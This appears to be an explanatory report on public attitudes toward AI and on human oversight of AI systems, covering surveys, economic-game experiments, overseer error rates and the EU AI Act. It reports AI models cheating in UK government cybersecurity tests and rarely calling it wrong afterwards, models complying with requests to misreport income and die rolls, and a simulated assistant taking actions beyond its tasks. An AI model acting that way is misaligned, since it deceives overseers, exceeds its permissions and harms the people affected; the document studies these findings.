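None of the Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and Rutgers questions described here has a matching version about a human. Some academic surveys do compare judgments of humans and machines. Chen and Xie's participants found the mine train sacrifice equally permissible for a repairman and a robot, although the margin of error on the difference between the two is about 8 points. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a human did.

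Neither survey shows the hostility one might expect from polls about AI alone. But both concern moral judgements in written stories, and people might answer questions about trust or who should be their boss differently.

### The moral standing of AI

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It asks mainly about "sentient" AIs, meaning ones that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Before the first wave in 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted some of the results. The institute later published these predictions alongside the survey answers.

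| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | about 15% | 37% |
| The welfare of robots and AIs is among the world's most important social issues | about 4% | 30% |
| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" | about 66% | 69% |

The forecasters were nearly right about people's fears but greatly underestimated their concern for AI. The public may care more than experts assume, but the format may also have inflated the figures, which include people who only "somewhat" agreed and leave out those with no opinion. People also tend to agree with statements on subjects they have hardly thought about, and it seems unlikely that three in ten Americans really considered the welfare of robots one of the world's most important issues in 2021.

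Another reason for caution is that a similar Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024). The same review concludes that the public would give sentient AIs some moral consideration, but less than it gives humans. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority supported any legal rights for robots.

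Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined the 2021 wave with two rounds of data from 2023, covering 3,500 Americans in total. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI rose significantly over those two years. According to the Sentience Institute, 71% agreed in 2023 that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect. Support for legal rights was almost unchanged at 38%.

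These answers need not conflict with the experiments in which people exploit machines. Someone who would never hurt a sentient AI may still feel no guilt about taking money from a machine she thinks is not sentient. In the 2024 wave, which surveyed 1,099 US adults in November and December, 17% believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure.

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Given the sample sizes, each 4-point rise could be due to chance, but the total rise of 8 points is unlikely to be. People might support a ban because they fear sentient AIs or because they fear that humans would mistreat them, so support for a ban is weak evidence about bias.

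#### Who answers the survey

The 2024 wave also included a test of sampling. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. Although they used the site's "representative sample" option, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Support for the ban was 57% on Prolific, 9 points lower than in the main sample, and this difference is larger than the change over three years of surveys.

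The Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI, although far more of them had talked to an AI (64% compared with 29%). Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of this gap, so weighting the answers to match the population would not have removed it. This is a reason to be careful with the Rutgers figures, which also come from a weighted online sample that was not drawn at random.

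Many of the experiments recruit people from such websites too. If people who express less concern for AI also treat it worse, these experiments may exaggerate how badly the general public would treat an AI agent.

### Whether attitudes predict behaviour

Many people use AI even though they say they do not trust it. In the YouGov poll, 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI and 63% had used it. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans must have used AI and also had little or no trust in it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Trust had hardly changed since the previous year.

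AI use at work has also grown quickly. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The figure reached 52% in the second quarter, including 15% who used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

People can use a tool without fully trusting it. They may ask a chatbot for dinner ideas but ignore its medical advice, or use it for a first draft and check the result. Some also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it.

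However, some behaviour seems to contradict what people say. In the 47-country study, fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on an AI's output without checking its accuracy. People who say they distrust AI may therefore not be careful with it.

Attitudes do have some influence on whether people use chatbots. Half of American adults never use them. Of these non-users, 45% (about 23% of all adults) told Gottfried and colleagues that doubts about accuracy were a major reason. Privacy was a major reason for 54% of non-users, and lack of interest for 60%. But people who avoid chatbots out of habit may give a more respectable reason when asked, so these figures may overstate how much distrust keeps people away.

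Studies that record both the same people's attitudes and their choices are more informative than comparisons between separate polls. In the dot-counting experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, trust in AI did not predict how people divided points. Attitudes were only weakly linked to choices among job applicants in the Philippines, where most of those who expected AI to harm them at work still chose the AI interviewer.

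One reason may be that the questions are too general. Worry about "AI in daily life" covers jobs, privacy, fake videos and much else, while a player in a game decides only how much to give one program. A question about that choice would probably predict it better. Even then, using AI and treating it fairly are different behaviours.

Poll respondents also give up nothing by choosing one answer over another. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that she would not work for an AI might decide differently if the job paid 20% more than her current one, or if her only other offer came from a human manager she disliked.

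## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

An overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's output and can correct, reject or stop it. Examples are a doctor reading an AI's suggested diagnosis and a programmer whose coding agent asks for permission to delete a file. The roles are reversed when an AI assigns people their work, rates it or sets their pay. How people divide money with a machine in an experiment is weak evidence about either relationship.

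### Generosity and the ability to catch errors

People who give an AI nothing in the dictator game show that they don't care whether it gets any money. Overseers don't need to care about that, because their job is to tell an AI's mistakes from its correct decisions, which takes knowledge of the task and enough time to check.

Dislike of AI might make a human overseer search harder for mistakes, but it might also make her reject correct decisions. Indifference could lead her to approve everything without looking. In the pooled experiments, people trusted AI agents about as much as humans, although they shared less with the AI agents.

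Researchers call rejecting good AI output under-reliance and accepting bad output over-reliance, or automation bias. The same overseer can do both, and the harm from each depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### When overriding an AI does net harm

Suppose that an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. An overseer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The number of correct decisions then changes by

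100*c* − 900*f*.

If she catches 40% of the errors, she corrects 40 decisions. She does net harm if she spoils more than 40 of the 900 correct ones, which happens once *f* exceeds 4.4%. At an *f* of 10%, she spoils 90 decisions and leaves 50 fewer correct than if she had not reviewed them.

More generally, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of its decisions, oversight does net harm when

*f* > *c* × *e*/(1 − *e*).

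As the AI improves, its overseer has to become more careful about overriding it. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the overseer catches 40% of its errors, she does more harm than good once she wrongly overrides more than 0.4% of its correct decisions.

General distrust of an AI does not help a reviewer oversee it. If the AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 900 of them correct, and she reverses one in ten at random, she corrects 10 errors but introduces 90 new ones, leaving 80 more than before. To reduce the number of errors, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one.

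The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, but one is often worse than the other. Blocking a safe command delays a programmer by a few seconds, while approving a dangerous one might delete a database. If a missed error does *w* times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the overseer's contribution becomes 100*cw* − 900*f*. The overseer who caught 40% of errors and spoiled 10% of correct decisions does more good than harm if *w* is above 2.25.

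### Overriding good advice and accepting bad advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In nearly all the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, where a positive value means the combination performed better), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

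Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows this contrast clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks and the participants came from the same pool.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
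|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, and people raised the number of correct answers by 17, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, they lowered the number of correct answers by 4, so they changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some errors. People from the same pool presumably felt much the same about AI in both tasks, but their own skill at the tasks differed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

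These experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, so more overseers are probably now worse at the task than the AI they oversee, as the people judging hotel reviews were.

Doctors have also made little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions, or they may not have known how to get them from the model. The hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues is a simpler case of under-reliance, since most managers kept the decision for themselves and lost money as a result.

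Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the formula, *c* was therefore about 0.2 for the first group and 0.46 for the second. Expertise helped, as it did with the birds, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

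That experiment did not test whether the radiologists would have followed a colleague's bad suggestion as readily. Two experiments on the evaluation of teachers did compare advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and they followed it no more often when it came from the algorithm. In the second experiment, they followed predictions of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. A later experiment with civil servants did not find this effect of ethnicity, so the evidence for it is mixed.

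If overseers follow advice selectively, their average performance can hide it. Suppose an overseer holds a stereotype that fits half of the AI's 100 errors, and she corrects 10% of those errors and 70% of the others. She corrects 40 errors overall, as before, but 45 of the 60 that remain affect the stereotyped group.

Doctors may over-rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help and found them nearly indistinguishable. The paper presents this as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

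### Approving an agent's actions unread

Coding agents, which write and run programs, often ask for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% of the actions were dangerous.

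A better test is to plant a dangerous action and see whether people reject it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

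One reason for caution is that Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many safe ones the check would block. But the testers' low stakes can't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same throughout.

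Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code, or because they want something different.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reading the finished code does not protect against an agent leaking a password while it works, since the leak may leave no trace in the code.

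Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who give their agents more freedom run into more problems, and presumably not because awareness makes people careless. Still, if worry made people vigilant, we would expect the opposite pattern.

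Lack of time may explain more than trust does. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", although another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. These habits are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not seek a representative sample.

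#### An experiment that measured both kinds of mistake

Few studies report both *c* and *f*. One that does is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

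If these rates held for an AI that made 100 bad decisions in 1,000, the overseer would stop about 60 of them and block about 53 good ones, a net gain of 6 or 7. In the experiment, where 39% of the actions were unrequested, the same rates would give a net gain of nearly 200 per 1,000. An overseer's value therefore depends heavily on how often the AI misbehaves, and an experiment with many planted errors will make her look more useful than she would be with a reliable AI.

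The true value of *c* may be higher, because some participants probably liked the extras. Of those who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another 35 participants could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The rules could have spared them from deciding each case, but they set 114 of the 140 rules to have the assistant ask them. When it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action. They answered fewer requests, so fatigue does not explain why they were more lenient. Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

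### Whether wariness is a mistake

Whether an overseer should be wary depends on which AI she oversees. Suppose one AI agent cheats in 2% of its runs and another in 50%. The overseer catches 40% of the runs with cheating but also rejects 10% of the honest ones. In 1,000 runs by the first agent, she catches 8 of the 20 with cheating and rejects 98 honest ones. In 1,000 runs by the second, she catches 200 with cheating and rejects 50 honest ones. If accepting a run with cheating is as harmful as rejecting an honest one, her wariness does more harm than good with the first agent and much more good than harm with the second. Most polls ask about AI in general, but no single attitude to AI can suit both agents.

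Asking an AI whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The British government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to count cheating, meaning actions that a test's rules prohibited or that went outside its scope, according to its July 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The monitor can miss cases, so the counts are minimums. All five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

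*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that following an AI's advice is usually rational, which makes over-reliance hard to study. A person who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will be wrong one time in ten, and that error doesn't mean she should have ignored the advice. But the study found that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer who doesn't admit doubt is less likely to ask a colleague or run another test.

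People's wariness of AI in economic games can be misplaced, as it was for those who played it safe against ChatGPT in the stag hunt. But developers who approve AI agents' commands without reading them could benefit from being more suspicious.

### Delegating dishonest work

An overseer also decides what the AI should try to do, and may want it to do something wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

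In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Machine: a rule for each of the six numbers | about 75% |
| Machine: a choice of example data to train it | about 50% |
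| Machine: a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. This resembles the behaviour of the players who persuaded themselves that nobody would receive a machine's earnings.

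How vague the instruction is may matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a human. Participants in these two experiments could not set the dial for a human assistant, and they might have given a human the same convenient hint. When participants in a later experiment wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked humans and language models to cheat about equally often. In a tax game that sent the tax to the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

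The machines' own behavior made a bigger difference. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports how often human assistants and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, 42% of the humans and 93% of the machine agents complied, and in the tax game, 26% and 61% did. The humans often refused even though they could earn a bonus for complying.

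A dishonest manager therefore faces some resistance from her staff, which she may avoid by replacing them with AI agents. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. The models in these experiments, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

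### When an AI manages people

Most Americans told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to work for an AI supervisor, but people who work under one object less than this suggests. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. People surveyed for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

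Workers may put up with worse treatment from an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI applied evaluation principles defined by humans, but it gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%. Workers were no less motivated and did not see their treatment as less fair. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally when an AI rates them, and warn that it could make exploitation easier.

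Anger at an unfair boss can lead workers to complain, slow down or leave, all of which give an employer a reason to pay fairly. Because people tend to blame machines less than humans, an employer who lets an AI set low wages might avoid that pressure. The reduced blame seen in short experiments may fade in a permanent job, especially once workers compare their pay with that of people elsewhere.

But in five other studies covered in the same review, some with a live manager based on OpenAI's GPT-3, workers felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions when an algorithm managed them. Workers seem to take having an AI manager as a sign that their job is simple. They could be less angry about a particular rating and still dislike what that implies about them.

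An AI manager can also make it harder to object to a bad decision. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that people assumed the AI's assignments were correct, and that they had less contact with the human managers and colleagues they used to negotiate exceptions with. A worker may follow an assignment she thinks is wrong if nobody is there to hear her reasons, so compliance is weak evidence of trust.

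None of these experiments tested whether people obey an AI that tells them to do something unethical, or how they behave when an AI watches them for misconduct. Observers would probably blame people who obeyed, since Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed a human who hacked bank accounts on an AI's orders.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or evaluate workers. An AI manager of the kind Dong and colleagues studied could therefore need a human overseer.

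Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those used in employment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in Section 2.

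Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The developers who knew of problems with coding agents were not more careful, and very experienced radiologists still got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the opposite mistake of overturning correct decisions, although an overseer who overturns 10% of them can do more damage than one who approves everything. A company could test its oversight by mixing known errors with correct decisions, without telling the overseers which were which, and counting how many of each they rejected.
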